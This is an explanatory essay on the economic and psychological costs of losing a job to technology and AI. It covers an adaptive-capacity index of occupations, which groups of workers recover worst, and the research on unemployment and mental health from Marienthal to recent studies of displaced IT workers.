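Changing occupation is costly after any layoff. Huckfeldt (2022), in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, found that job losers who switched occupation initially lost more than twice as much in earnings as those who stayed in the same one. The switchers were still well behind ten years later, while the others had recovered within four. Pung and Simon (2019), in *Career Trajectories of Displaced Workers*, describe larger losses when the new job uses fewer skills than the old one, or different ones.

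Technology can also remove the better jobs that a displaced worker might later have moved up to. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, used more than 18 million résumés to estimate an occupation's "career value," the lifetime earnings a worker in it can expect, counting likely moves to other occupations. A simplified version of the definition is

$$V_o = w_o + \beta \sum_j p_{oj} V_j$$

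where $w_o$ is this year's pay in occupation $o$, $p_{oj}$ is the chance that someone in $o$ will be in occupation $j$ next year, and $\beta$ discounts the future. Take a job that pays $40,000, with a 20 percent chance of a move to a $60,000 job next year. Ignoring discounting, it is worth $84,000 over two years. If the chance falls to 10 percent, it is worth $82,000, though nobody's current pay has changed.

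Each additional industrial robot per 1,000 workers lowered local career values by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. About two-thirds of the drop came from lower wages and a third from fewer moves into better-paid occupations. Petrova and colleagues based these estimates on robot adoption in Europe so that local American conditions would not distort them. The figures end in 2016 and cover everyone in the area, including people who kept their jobs. But displaced workers who restart in lower-paying jobs depend more than most on later moves into better-paid work.

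### What technology adds to a layoff

Whatever the cause, displaced workers risk weeks without pay, the loss of a generous employer or a job that suited them well, and a higher chance of losing the next job too. In Goldman's figures, these common setbacks lower earnings growth over ten years by about 5 percentage points, and coming from an occupation disrupted by technology lowers it by about 5 more.

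Technological displacement is better understood as a matter of degree than as a separate kind of layoff. Braxton and Taska's 45 percent figure covers displaced workers of all kinds, and software requirements rose in every broad group of occupations between 2007 and 2017. The ordinary displaced workers in Goldman's comparison therefore probably lost some pay to changing technology too.

Technology makes recovery harder mostly by pushing workers to change occupations, often for lower pay, and by lengthening the job search when their occupation is shrinking. Both effects also reach people who lost their jobs for other reasons. A typist whose employer went bankrupt was applying for the same few typing jobs as one whose employer bought word processors that year. The reason an employer gives for a layoff is therefore a poor guide to how hard recovery will be. The number of openings left in the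 occupation and whether the worker still qualifies for them are more useful guides.

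## Which workers bear the costs?

The workers whose jobs overlap most with what AI can do are, on average, better able to cope with a layoff than other Americans. They tend to have more savings and to live in places with more jobs. A smaller group, mostly women in clerical work, is just as exposed but lacks those advantages. Age, schooling and location also matter, often more than occupation. The displacement figures leave out some of the people who may lose most, including freelancers and call-center staff in other countries.

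### How the adaptive-capacity index works

An exposure score treats a programmer with a year's pay in the bank much like a clerk of 61 with no savings, if AI could do the same share of their tasks. Manning and Aguirre built an index of adaptive capacity, a measure of how well workers in an occupation could manage a job change, to separate such cases. It covers 356 occupations, with 95.9 percent of the US workforce, and has four components:

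- **Savings:** the median worker's wealth minus unsecured debt, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses, which are hard to turn into cash.
- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills and activities resemble those of other occupations.
- **Job density:** how many people work per square mile in the areas where the occupation's workers are.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

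The skills component is the most complicated. For occupation $i$ it is

$$T_i = \frac{\sum_j E_j\,(1+g_j)\,s_{ij}}{\sum_j E_j\,(1+g_j)}$$

where $E_j$ is the number of people who work in another occupation $j$, $g_j$ is that occupation's projected growth over ten years, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the two sets of skills. An occupation scores well if its skills resemble those of large or growing occupations.

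Manning and Aguirre convert each component to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and reverse the sign for age. They average the four z-scores with equal weights and rank the occupations from 0 to 100. A score of 14 means the occupation's workers have, on average, more capacity than 14 percent of American workers.

Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, about 18.6 million would be. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for capacity, compared with about 9.3 million if the two were unrelated. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), reports that 86 percent of these 6.1 million workers, or about 5.2 million, are women.

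The link between exposure and capacity looks solid. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) rebuilt the index with public data and found a correlation of 0.47, against 0.50 in the original. The size of the vulnerable group is much less certain. All 6.1 million workers in it are in ten occupations, and 3.8 million of them are general office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance agents, who score 22, 23 and 24, just below the cutoff of 25. If office clerks alone scored 26, the group would shrink to 3.6 million. In another version of their paper, which covers 300 occupations, Manning and Aguirre put it at 3.3 million.

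### A secretary and a web designer

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Computer network architects | 56% | 99 | 177,000 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |

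Web designers are more exposed than secretaries but have the highest possible capacity score. To see how that can happen, suppose secretaries have z-scores of −0.3 for savings, −0.4 for skills, −0.3 for density and −1.4 for age. Suppose designers have 1.3, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.6. The averages are

$$\frac{-0.3-0.4-0.3-1.4}{4} = -0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1.3+1.1+1.4+1.6}{4} = 1.35$$

These z-scores are invented, but similar averages would put the two occupations near their real ranks. In the example, secretaries score a little below average on three components and far below on age, so they rank low mostly because many are near retirement. A 28-year-old secretary would have much better prospects than the score suggests.

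The same goes for people in high-scoring jobs. Manning and colleagues compare two network architects who both have a score of 99, a 30-year-old with varied experience in San Francisco and a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market.

Allison Elias, who studies the history of clerical work at the University of Virginia, told the Washington Post that secretaries often hoped new office technology would free them for higher-level work, but employers tended to expect more work from them for the same or lower pay (*See which jobs are most threatened by AI*, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The index doesn't measure this risk. Elias also expects clerical workers to have little say in how their employers use AI.

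### Objections to the index

Of the four components, savings correlate most strongly with exposure, at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for density and 0.23 for skills. The finding that most exposed workers could cope therefore depends heavily on their savings. Savings clearly help people pay the rent while they look for work, but the evidence that they lead to a better job is weaker. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search longer but did not noticeably raise their next wage. In another, laid-off workers who received a lump sum were more likely to get back into permanent jobs.

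In his discussion of a September 2025 draft of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers," the economist Dimitris Papanikolaou (2025) argues that a technology that affects every task in an occupation a little is more dangerous than one that takes over a few tasks completely. Automatic switching took over a telephone operator's whole job, while software that files an economist's expenses leaves the economist more time for economics. Exposure scores don't distinguish between the two cases.

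He also warns that workers can lose out even when demand for their occupation grows. In his research with Kogan and colleagues, people already in the affected jobs lost out, while newcomers to the same occupations earned more. More than half of the average damage from new technology came from workers who changed employers and took a large loss of earnings.

Papanikolaou would include home equity in the index, because a house is the main way many households save, and would base the weights on evidence about what helps displaced workers. The January 2026 version still uses equal weights and leaves housing out of the main index. Counting housing would probably raise the scores of occupations with many older homeowners, perhaps including some clerical ones.

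Another weakness of the formula for transferable skills is that projected growth affects only the relative weight of each destination. If every other occupation lost half its jobs, $1+g_j$ would be 0.5 everywhere and cancel out, so nobody's score would change. A web designer could have skills that suit a dozen related jobs and still be stuck if AI reduced hiring in all of them. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index is likely to be most informative when related occupations stay stable, because the research behind it mostly covers local layoffs.

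### Do high scorers actually recover better?

So far, reemployment rates give the index little support. In the January 2026 survey, workers displaced from sales and office jobs were about as likely to be working again as managers and professionals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job and employment status* gives a finer breakdown for the previous survey. In January 2024, 68.4 percent of people displaced from office and administrative support jobs were working, compared with 71.9 percent from professional jobs and 55.9 percent from management, business and financial jobs. A quarter of that last group, which includes financial analysts (who score 99 on the index) and marketing managers (100), were unemployed.

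These figures are a weak test, though, because the survey groups are so broad. The reemployment rate also makes workers with savings look worse off than they are, because they can wait for a good offer and so are more likely to be unemployed on the survey date than workers who have to take the first job available. A fair test would compare occupations by earnings several years after displacement, and nobody has done that for workers displaced since ChatGPT's release.

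Job-finding rates are a more serious problem for the index, because they have fallen most among people from AI-exposed occupations who used to be steadily employed, many of whom would probably score well. Borovičková and Macaluso note that steadily employed people have historically found new jobs faster than anyone else, so a large fall may only have narrowed their lead. But the fall does show that a good work history protects workers less than it used to. The index seems a reasonable guide to who could get through months without pay, but it hasn't been shown to predict who will find a job.

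### Age

Older displaced workers are much less likely to be working again. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 72.9 percent of long-tenured displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had a job in January 2026, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6 percent of those 65 and over. The first two groups differ by nearly 16 points. Manning and Aguirre cite about the same gap between workers aged 55 to 64 and those aged 35 to 44, from Farber's *Employment, Hours, and Earnings Consequences of Job Loss* (2017).

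Some older people are content to retire, so not all of the gap reflects hardship. But the share of displaced men aged 55 to 64 who had left the labor force fell by 17 percentage points between the last two surveys, to 19.6 percent. Fewer of them may be able to afford to stop working, or more of them may have found work.

The best evidence on how age interacts with other factors comes from Sweden. In *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, Athey, Simon and colleagues (2026) compared workers at closing workplaces with similar workers elsewhere. They used machine learning to predict each person's earnings loss from dozens of characteristics, then tested the predictions on closures left out of the training data.

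Workers' earnings fell 24 percent on average in the first year after a closure. The tenth of workers with the largest predicted losses lost 46 percent, and the tenth with the smallest lost 5.9 percent. Over seven years, the first group lost the equivalent of 1.98 years of their earlier pay and the second lost 0.36 years.

Older workers lost more at every level of schooling. The hardest-hit workers had also earned less than the median before the closure and were more likely to lose a job in the first place. Most of their loss came from not working rather than from working for less. The best simple rule the researchers found for identifying them from two characteristics was to pick older workers in routine occupations. This description fits the clerical group in the American index fairly well, although many of the Swedish workers with large losses had worked in factories.

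Being young may protect workers less if AI does their work instead of helping them do it. In Kogan and colleagues' data, labor-saving technologies hurt workers of every age. Age mattered mainly with technologies that complemented labor, perhaps because older workers found the new tools harder to learn.

### Education

Researchers disagree about whether graduates lose more or less than other displaced workers. Athey and colleagues found that people with less schooling lost more at every age. But a 2018 study by Braga, which Manning and Aguirre review, found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree took wage cuts of 20 percent, against 3 percent for people who had not finished high school. Braga attributes the difference to graduates losing more firm-specific training.

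Both results can be right, because they measure different things. Wages exist only for people who have found work, while Athey and colleagues count everyone's annual earnings, including zeros. Suppose 95 of every 100 displaced graduates find work at 20 percent less pay, and 70 of every 100 dropouts find work at 3 percent less. The group's earnings as a share of what they were before are

$$0.95 \times 0.80 = 0.76 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.70 \times 0.97 \approx 0.68$$

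In this example, the graduates lose 24 percent of their earnings and the dropouts 32 percent, even though the graduates' wage cut is far larger. The reemployment rates are made up, but the gap between them doesn't need to be very wide for the group with the smaller wage cut to lose more.

College graduates have also been less likely to lose their jobs. *Job Loss in the Great Recession and its Aftermath* (Farber, 2015) reports that 19.4 percent of workers with twelve years of schooling lost a job between 2007 and 2009, compared with 11 percent of those with at least sixteen. That advantage could shrink with generative AI, which overlaps more with graduates' work than earlier automation did. If layoffs of graduates become more common, the large wage cuts that laid-off graduates take will matter more.

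### Sex

Women do not seem to recover much worse than men from the average layoff. Among long-tenured displaced workers, 64 percent of women and 68 percent of men were working again in January 2026, rates the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes as similar. A larger share of women were still looking for work (21.7 percent, compared with 15.1 percent of men), and a slightly smaller share had left the labor force. In Davis and von Wachter's long-run estimates, women lost slightly fewer years of pay than men.

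The argument that AI will harm women more therefore depends mainly on which jobs they hold. Most displaced workers will be women if employers replace secretaries and office clerks before managers, but men if AI mainly displaces programmers. The 86 percent figure describes who would be hurt in the first case but doesn't estimate how likely that case is.

### Place

Workers in the most exposed, least adaptable occupations are spread fairly evenly across the United States. They make up between 2.4 and 6.9 percent of employment in every metropolitan and small urban area that Manning and Aguirre studied, and between 3.1 and 5.2 percent in nine-tenths of these areas. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. In San Jose, in Silicon Valley, the share is 2.9 percent.

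Even if the share differs only slightly, what happens to workers next could differ greatly. If the university in a town of 30,000 cuts its clerical staff, the laid-off workers may all apply to the same few employers. In Sweden, losses were largest in thinly populated places with high unemployment and few kinds of industry, and displaced workers rarely moved away to find work.

The pattern is less clear in American survey data. In January 2026, about 27 percent of displaced workers in the Middle Atlantic states, which include New York, were unemployed, compared with about 10 percent in the Pacific states. Both regions have large, dense cities, so density alone can't explain the difference. The difference may be partly due to chance, because the survey sample includes few displaced workers in any one region.

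### Young people who were never hired

Surveys of displaced workers don't include people who never got a first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a 19 percent gap in young people's employment, mostly because such people were not hired. *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), from the Dallas Fed, reports a similar pattern.

Estimates of the effect on unemployment differ. Capital Analytics Associates' *Low-hire, low-fire market still strains young workers* reports that St. Louis Fed researchers attribute 1.68 percentage points of recent college graduates' unemployment rate to AI-related changes in hiring. That is more than five times the effect on workers aged 25 to 64 and eight times the effect on young people with only a high school diploma. The researchers think the general decline in job openings matters more.

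Other Fed researchers, quoted in The Daily Upside's *Don't blame AI for youth unemployment as low-hire, low-fire job market continues*, note that youth unemployment began rising before AI spread. When they compared younger and older workers in occupations with the same AI exposure, the young still did worse. Remote work could be one reason, since it makes new staff harder to train. But the comparison doesn't rule out AI as a cause. If chatbots can do a junior analyst's work but not a senior analyst's, AI would create a gap between young and old in the same occupation.

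The Richmond Fed's data show only a modest fall in the job-finding rate of new entrants, which suggests that many young people are finding some kind of work. But that rate also counts a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and took a job in a coffee shop. Manning and Aguirre cite research on people who graduated in recessions, some of whom earned less for years afterwards. Nobody yet knows whether a slow fall in entry-level hiring has the same effect.

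### Freelancers

Freelancers can lose most of their income without losing a job. The US survey collects little information about them. Farber explains that since 1994, interviewers have not asked people whose self-employment ended what happened to them next. The California benefit claims that Hyman and colleagues used also exclude self-employed people.

Translators are the most exposed of the low-capacity occupations that Manning and Aguirre list, with an exposure of 82 percent and a capacity score of 29. The count of 53,000 translators comes from a survey of employers, so it omits those who work for themselves.

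Take a freelance translator who does ten assignments a month at $300 each. Her clients start to use AI for first drafts. Five of them still pay the full price, four pay $120 for her to correct the machine's version, and one stops calling:

$$5 \times \$300 + 4 \times \$120 = \$1{,}980$$

She has lost 34 percent of her income but only one assignment. She was not laid off, and she still counts as employed in every official statistic. Counting her clients would also understate the loss, so a useful study would need records of fees as well as assignments. It would also need to follow people who left the trade, because averaging only those who remain leaves out the ones who did worst.

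### Call-center workers abroad

Many American, British and Australian companies buy customer service from contractors in the Philippines and India. If a bank in Ohio replaces a contractor's agents in Manila with a chatbot, the contractor may lay people off, but those workers do not appear in US payrolls, benefit claims or displaced-worker surveys. The bank may have no job cuts of its own to announce. Estimates of how many Americans AI has displaced are therefore a poor guide to how many workers American companies have displaced worldwide by using AI.

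The adaptive-capacity scores don't apply to these workers either, because they are based on Americans' savings, ages and local job markets. A call-center agent in Manila may be young and live in a very dense city, which would help on two of the four components. Those advantages would matter less if most of the nearby jobs that use the same English and telephone skills are in other call centers, which are buying the same software.

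The gains from automation may also go to a different country from the losses. When an Ohio bank cuts costs by replacing customer service agents in Manila with AI, its customers and shareholders spend most of the savings in the United States. Some of that spending may create jobs there, but the displaced agents can't easily apply for them.

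## What does losing a job do to a person besides cutting income?

Unemployed people are, on average, more anxious and depressed than people with jobs. Lost income explains part of the difference, but *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) finds that unemployment lowers well-being even after adjusting for income. Some displaced workers also become disoriented when they lose the daily structure, identity, social contact and purpose that came with the job. The classic description of this comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village that lost its only large employer in the Great Depression.

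### Marienthal

Marienthal was a textile village about 20 miles southeast of Vienna. Its factory shut down in stages from the summer of 1929, and by January 1932, 367 of its 478 families had no one with a job. A team of psychologists spent that winter collecting family histories, meal records, diaries and hour-by-hour accounts of people's days. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel called the villagers' unlimited free time a "tragic gift" in *Marienthal*.

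The villagers had more time to read, but loans from the workers' library fell 49 percent between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging and had recently taken over another village's collection. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell 60 percent between 1927 and 1930, although unemployed readers paid only four groschen a copy. A lighter paper with the same politics cost ten groschen, but its subscriptions fell only 27 percent.

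Near the end of their stay, the researchers noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women, so they secretly timed them from a window. Of 33 men who walked without stopping, 18 went at about two miles an hour, compared with 4 of 17 women. About two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice along a stretch of roughly 300 meters, but only about one woman in six did.

The men could report little about their days besides getting up, eating and going to bed. They listed five-minute errands to account for the hours in between. One man's entry for late morning read, "In the meantime midday comes around." Of 100 men, 88 were not wearing a watch.

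Many of the women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had meals to cook and clothes to mend, and they kept their sense of time. Jahoda and colleagues described them as unpaid rather than unemployed. Even so, many wanted to go back to the factory, where they had worked eight hours before starting the housework. One 29-year-old said she wanted to return "not only for the money," because a woman alone within her own four walls wasn't really alive.

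The researchers estimated that 70 percent of the families were resigned, meaning that they looked after the home and children but made no plans. Another 23 percent were unbroken and still looked for work, and 7 percent were in despair or apathetic. These shares are partly impressions, because the detailed records covered 100 families whom local people had picked out as the neediest, and the researchers judged the rest from general acquaintance. About sixty people had emigrated, most of them under 40, so some of the most energetic villagers were missing.

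Marienthal is good evidence of what disorientation looks like, but not of how often it follows a layoff. The researchers had no comparison village and visited in winter, when there was little to do on the garden plots. Almost everyone in the village had lost work at once, and there was no other large employer nearby. A laid-off programmer in a big city has a much better chance of finding another job, but also has neighbors who still go to work.

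### The missing job or the missing money

Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory. People take jobs to earn money, which she called the manifest function of work, but a job also has five unintended benefits, which she called latent functions. It gives the day a schedule (time structure), brings regular contact with people outside the family (social contact), makes a person part of a larger effort (collective purpose), earns them some respect (status), and gets them to do things they would otherwise put off (activity). Jahoda thought that people need all five to stay mentally healthy, and that hobbies or voluntary work can rarely supply enough of them, a claim that later studies have tested.

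The psychologist David Fryer replied that this theory gave too little weight to poverty. In his account, people without money can't pursue their goals or plan ahead, and that damages their mental health. An unemployed man may look passive because he can't afford to do the things he would like to do.

The evidence from Marienthal can support either view, that people suffered from losing income or from losing things to do. Families lost their benefits if anyone did any work for pay, and the authorities cut off one man because he had earned a little by playing the mouth organ, so staying idle was a sensible way to protect the family's income. Better-off families also coped better. Unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month per adult, counting women and children as less than one adult each, while families in despair or apathy had 19 to 25. But the women were as poor as their husbands and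 still kept their sense of time, which suggests that having things to do, rather than money, protected them.

Paul, Scholl and colleagues tested the theory by pooling 106 studies in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (2023). The table below gives two of their results, both in standard deviations. The gap is how much better off employed people are than unemployed people. The link is how much mental health improves when an item rises by one standard deviation and the other five stay the same.

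| | Gap between employed and unemployed | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Financial situation | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Money has the strongest single link with mental health, as Fryer would expect. Multiplying each gap by its link gives a rough idea of how much each item contributes to the difference in mental health between employed and unemployed people. Money contributes

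$$0.73 \times 0.20 \approx 0.15$$

and the five latent functions together contribute

$$0.94(0.13) + 0.59(0.15) + 0.51(0.03) + 0.45(0.16) + 0.39(0.05) \approx 0.32$$

By this estimate, money accounts for about a third of the difference and the latent functions for two-thirds. The split is uncertain because depressed people may judge their days emptier and their finances worse than they are. Money also affects the latent functions, since someone who can't afford a bus fare or a coffee will see fewer people.

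### How much distress job loss causes

*Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) gives the most cited estimate of the difference in mental health between unemployed and employed people. It combined 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed them over time. Unemployed people scored 0.51 standard deviations higher on distress than employed people, and about 34 percent of them had psychological problems, compared with 16 percent of employed people.

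Unemployment doesn't necessarily cause that whole gap. People who are already depressed may be more likely to lose their jobs and may then take longer to find new ones, which researchers call selection. One way to deal with this is to follow the same people from work into unemployment. In Paul and Moser's longitudinal studies, moving into unemployment raised symptoms by only 0.19 standard deviations, according to Gedikli and colleagues. Sterud, Lunde and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, pooled 38 longitudinal studies, most of them newer, and also found 0.19, but rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

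To see what the smaller number means, suppose that distress follows a bell curve and that 16 percent of employed people are above the threshold for a psychological problem. If unemployment shifts everyone's distress up by $d$ standard deviations, the share above the threshold becomes

$$1 - \Phi(0.99 - d)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. A shift of 0.51 raises the share to about 32 percent, close to the 34 percent that Paul and Moser report. A shift of 0.19 raises it to 21 percent. Unemployment would then cause a psychological problem in about one person in 20, instead of about one in six.

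The longitudinal figure may be too low. Many workers know a layoff is coming, and their distress rises before it happens. Miele (2024), in *The Mental Health and Labor Market Effects of Anticipating Job Loss*, found this among British workers whose jobs were about to end. If researchers take their "before" measurement after distress has started to rise, they miss part of the harm, just as a late baseline understates lost earnings. People also tend to report fewer symptoms when they answer the same questionnaire again, so studies without a comparison group can miss a real increase in symptoms.

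Paul, Zechmann and Moser (2016) report in *Psychische Folgen von Arbeitsplatzverlust und Arbeitslosigkeit*, a German-language review, that people who lost their jobs during a study had been more distressed beforehand than people who kept theirs. Distressed workers may be more likely to lose their jobs, or these workers may have been distressed because they saw the layoff coming.

Studies of plant closures avoid much of the selection problem, because everyone loses their job whatever their state of mind. Paul and Moser found that the effect on mental health was only slightly weaker in these studies than in others, which is the best evidence in their work that unemployment itself causes much of the harm.

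Economists have been more skeptical. In *Unemployment and Health*, Picchio and Ubaldi (2022) collected 327 results from 65 articles on physical and mental health. About 58 percent showed a significant harm from unemployment, and nearly all the rest showed no effect. The average harm was small, and smaller still in studies that tried to rule out reverse causation. Picchio and Ubaldi also found signs that journals favor significant results from some of the methods economists use to establish cause, which would make even those estimates too large. The harm was mostly psychological, so an average that includes physical health understates the effect on mental health.

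Unemployment probably causes distress, with an average effect closer to 0.2 standard deviations than to 0.5. The average effect on displaced workers may be smaller, because these studies compare unemployed people with employed people, and some displaced workers find a new job within weeks.

Paul and Moser found that unemployment was linked to more distress among men and blue-collar workers, and in countries with unequal incomes or weak unemployment protection. The office workers most exposed to AI might therefore cope better than the factory workers in older studies. But the studies Paul and Moser reviewed were published between 1963 and 2004, and some newer research suggests that unemployment now affects men and women more equally.

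### Whether the distress fades

Paul and Moser found that distress rises steeply during the first nine months of unemployment. In the second year it settles at a lower level that is still clearly higher than among people with jobs. The psychologists Peter Warr and Paul Jackson proposed two possible reasons for this partial recovery, which Paul and colleagues describe in their 2016 review. People may find interests outside the labor market that replace some of what a job gave them, or they may come to care less about having a job. The second adjustment closely resembles the resignation in Marienthal. Distress may rise again after two and a half years, but few studies have followed anyone that long.

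Other reviews disagree about whether longer unemployment does more harm. Gedikli and colleagues found that it does, while Picchio and Ubaldi found that short and long spells affect health equally. Comparing short and long spells can mislead because the people still out of work after two years aren't the same mix as those out of work after two months. Distress will appear to grow with time if the most distressed people take longest to find a job, even when nobody gets worse, and it will appear to fade if people who can't bear being unemployed take the first job they can get.

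In a study of unemployed German blue-collar workers, those who at first hoped to find work soon but didn't ended up worse off than those who had been pessimistic from the start. People who search hard for a job also tend to have slightly worse mental health, perhaps because they get more rejections. One man in Marienthal wrote 130 applications in his first year without a job and got no replies. When the researchers met him, he was spending half the day in bed to save on breakfast and heating.

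People displaced from AI-exposed jobs seem to spend an extra month searching for work. For most of them, that month would fall within the nine months when distress rises fastest.

Sterud and colleagues found that symptoms of distress fell after reemployment, by 0.27 standard deviations relative to a comparison group and by 0.19 relative only to people's own earlier scores. These improvements are at least as large as the average harm of becoming unemployed, which suggests that much of the distress is reversible. But the averages don't separate good jobs from bad ones. The Danish study *Fixed-term contract positions, unemployment and mental ill health* found no significant difference in psychiatric treatment rates between people on fixed-term contracts and unemployed people. People who go into temporary work may differ from those who stay unemployed, so the study doesn't prove that insecure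 jobs give no protection, but it is a reason not to treat every new job as a recovery.

### Deaths after displacement

Some long-term studies find that displaced workers die sooner. The best-known American study, by Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, found higher death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who had lost their jobs. *Artificial Intelligence, Job Loss, and the Psychiatric Significance of Work*, a 2026 commentary in *Psychiatric Times*, describes a higher risk of death that lasts for years or even decades, especially among mid-career and long-serving workers.

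Illness and heavy drinking can lead to job loss and also shorten people's lives, which makes it hard to tell how much of the link between unemployment and death is causal. Researchers still disagree about this. Studies of mass layoffs and closures are more convincing than comparisons of unemployed and employed people.

Picchio and Ubaldi describe a review of 16 studies in which long-term unemployment was associated with higher odds of suicide, especially in the first five years after the job loss. Severe depression can lead to both unemployment and suicide, so the association alone doesn't show how many of those deaths a job would have prevented.

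### What workers displaced by AI report

The most detailed evidence on displacement by AI comes from India. *Psychological impacts of AI-induced job displacement among Indian IT professionals* (Sharma, Deb and colleagues, 2025, *International Journal of Qualitative Studies on Health and Well-being*) draws on interviews with 12 men and 12 women aged 25 to 45, who were developers, testers, designers and support staff in four large technology centers. Not all had lost a job. Some were still employed but without a project ("on the bench"), and others had moved to less skilled work.

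Sharma and colleagues grouped the answers into six themes: shock, loss of professional identity, constant worry about the future, withdrawal from other people, good and bad ways of coping, and a feeling that the employer had betrayed them. "They said AI would assist us. But it replaced us," said a 41-year-old support manager. A 33-year-old engineer muted her office chat groups so she wouldn't have to explain why she was out of work. Some people took courses, and one said a cloud-computing certificate had given her a sense of direction. Others drank or watched television for weeks.

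Much of this resembles what unemployed workers experienced in Marienthal. A 29-year-old tester who binge-watched shows for two months said he didn't know how to be productive without deadlines, which is close to Jahoda's idea that a job structures a person's time. The loss of professional identity seems more specific to AI. Several participants felt their skills had become obsolete, while the weavers of Marienthal knew their factory had closed in an economic crisis.

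This difference could make AI layoffs harder to bear, because a worker who blames an outdated skill may have less hope of using it elsewhere. But it could also make them easier to bear. Earlier research linked poorer well-being to blaming oneself for a job loss, and a worker replaced by AI can blame the technology instead. The interviews can't settle this, because Sharma and colleagues didn't speak to anyone laid off for other reasons.

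Some participants also came through referrals from other participants, which tends to produce a group with similar experiences. A panel of 20 experts, mostly psychologists, managers and academics, reviewed the themes over three rounds, and each theme needed the support of at least 80 percent of them. Their agreement makes the themes more plausible, but it doesn't show how common these reactions are or whether AI caused them.

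Two other studies have similar limits. *Algorithmic anxiety* analyzes a Reddit discussion that asked people who had lost jobs to AI what had happened. About half of the material was negative, but the question invited bad experiences, and the researchers could not check who had lost a job. *Too old, too foreign, too replaceable?* covers interviews with 32 highly skilled immigrants. The 13 whose accounts suggested strong displacement also scored higher on a questionnaire about job insecurity, averaging 4.34 compared with 3.28 for the group with moderate displacement. The scores only weakly confirm the accounts, because people who have just told an interviewer that AI upended their career are likely to score high on insecurity.

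All three studies lack a comparison group and a measure of mental health before the job loss. A better study would follow people displaced from AI-exposed jobs alongside people displaced from other jobs and people who kept theirs. Without such a study, researchers can describe how some workers feel after losing work to AI, but they can't estimate whether, or by how much, it is worse than an ordinary layoff.

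### Fear of losing a job to AI

Far more people fear losing a job to AI than have lost one. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. The average was 25 percent among those who used AI at work and 18 percent among those who didn't, although the researchers asked nonusers this question only in the final wave.

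The averages hide a wide spread. Among nonusers, 53 percent put the risk below 5 percent. If those people said 2 percent on average, the remaining 47 percent must have averaged

$$\frac{18 - 0.53 \times 2}{0.47} \approx 36 \text{ percent}$$

to bring the overall figure to 18. The typical worker is therefore calmer than the average suggests, while a large minority is very worried.

Taken literally, a 20 percent risk means about 32 million Americans will lose their jobs to AI in two years. Employers have so far attributed less than 1 percent of that number of job cuts to AI, and Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in layoffs or job advertisements in exposed occupations. But the workers surveyed in March 2026 were thinking of the period up to March 2028, so it is too early to say they were wrong.

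Workers are usually fairly good at judging their risk of losing a job. In 2024, Americans put their chance of losing a job for any reason within a year at 13 percent on average, and the actual rate was about 16 percent. Over two years, a 13 percent yearly risk adds up to

$$1 - 0.87^2 \approx 24 \text{ percent}$$

Taken literally, workers' two answers would mean that AI causes more than four-fifths of all the job losses they expect. It seems more likely that people give a higher number for a frightening cause when asked about it alone than when it is listed with all the other reasons they might lose a job.

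People who used AI more were also more afraid, even compared with others in the same broad occupation. Using AI for ten more hours a week was associated with a risk estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. The most fearful users were more likely than others to use AI for programming and mathematics, and less likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think people learn what AI can replace by watching it do central parts of their job. Some of the link could run the other way, if worried workers use AI more to keep up.

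Fear of losing a job can harm even workers who never lose it. Picchio and Ubaldi describe a review of 15 longitudinal studies in which job insecurity raised the risk of later depression about as much as unemployment did. When a job does end, the warning can help. Among the British workers in Miele's study, whose jobs did end, those who moved to another position before theirs closed avoided more than 70 percent of the damage to their working lives. Workers who spend years fearing a layoff that never happens suffer the distress without that benefit.

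Two researchers at the University of Florida have proposed the term "AI replacement dysfunction" for the distress that AI causes in workers who have lost a job or expect to. Landymore, in *It Turns Out That Constantly Telling Workers They’re About to Be Replaced*, reports that the proposed symptoms include anxiety, insomnia, paranoia and loss of identity. To identify it, clinicians would ask open-ended questions and rule out other causes, such as substance abuse. The researchers stress that it is not a recognized diagnosis, although Hartley and colleagues write that psychiatrists have "identified a syndrome."

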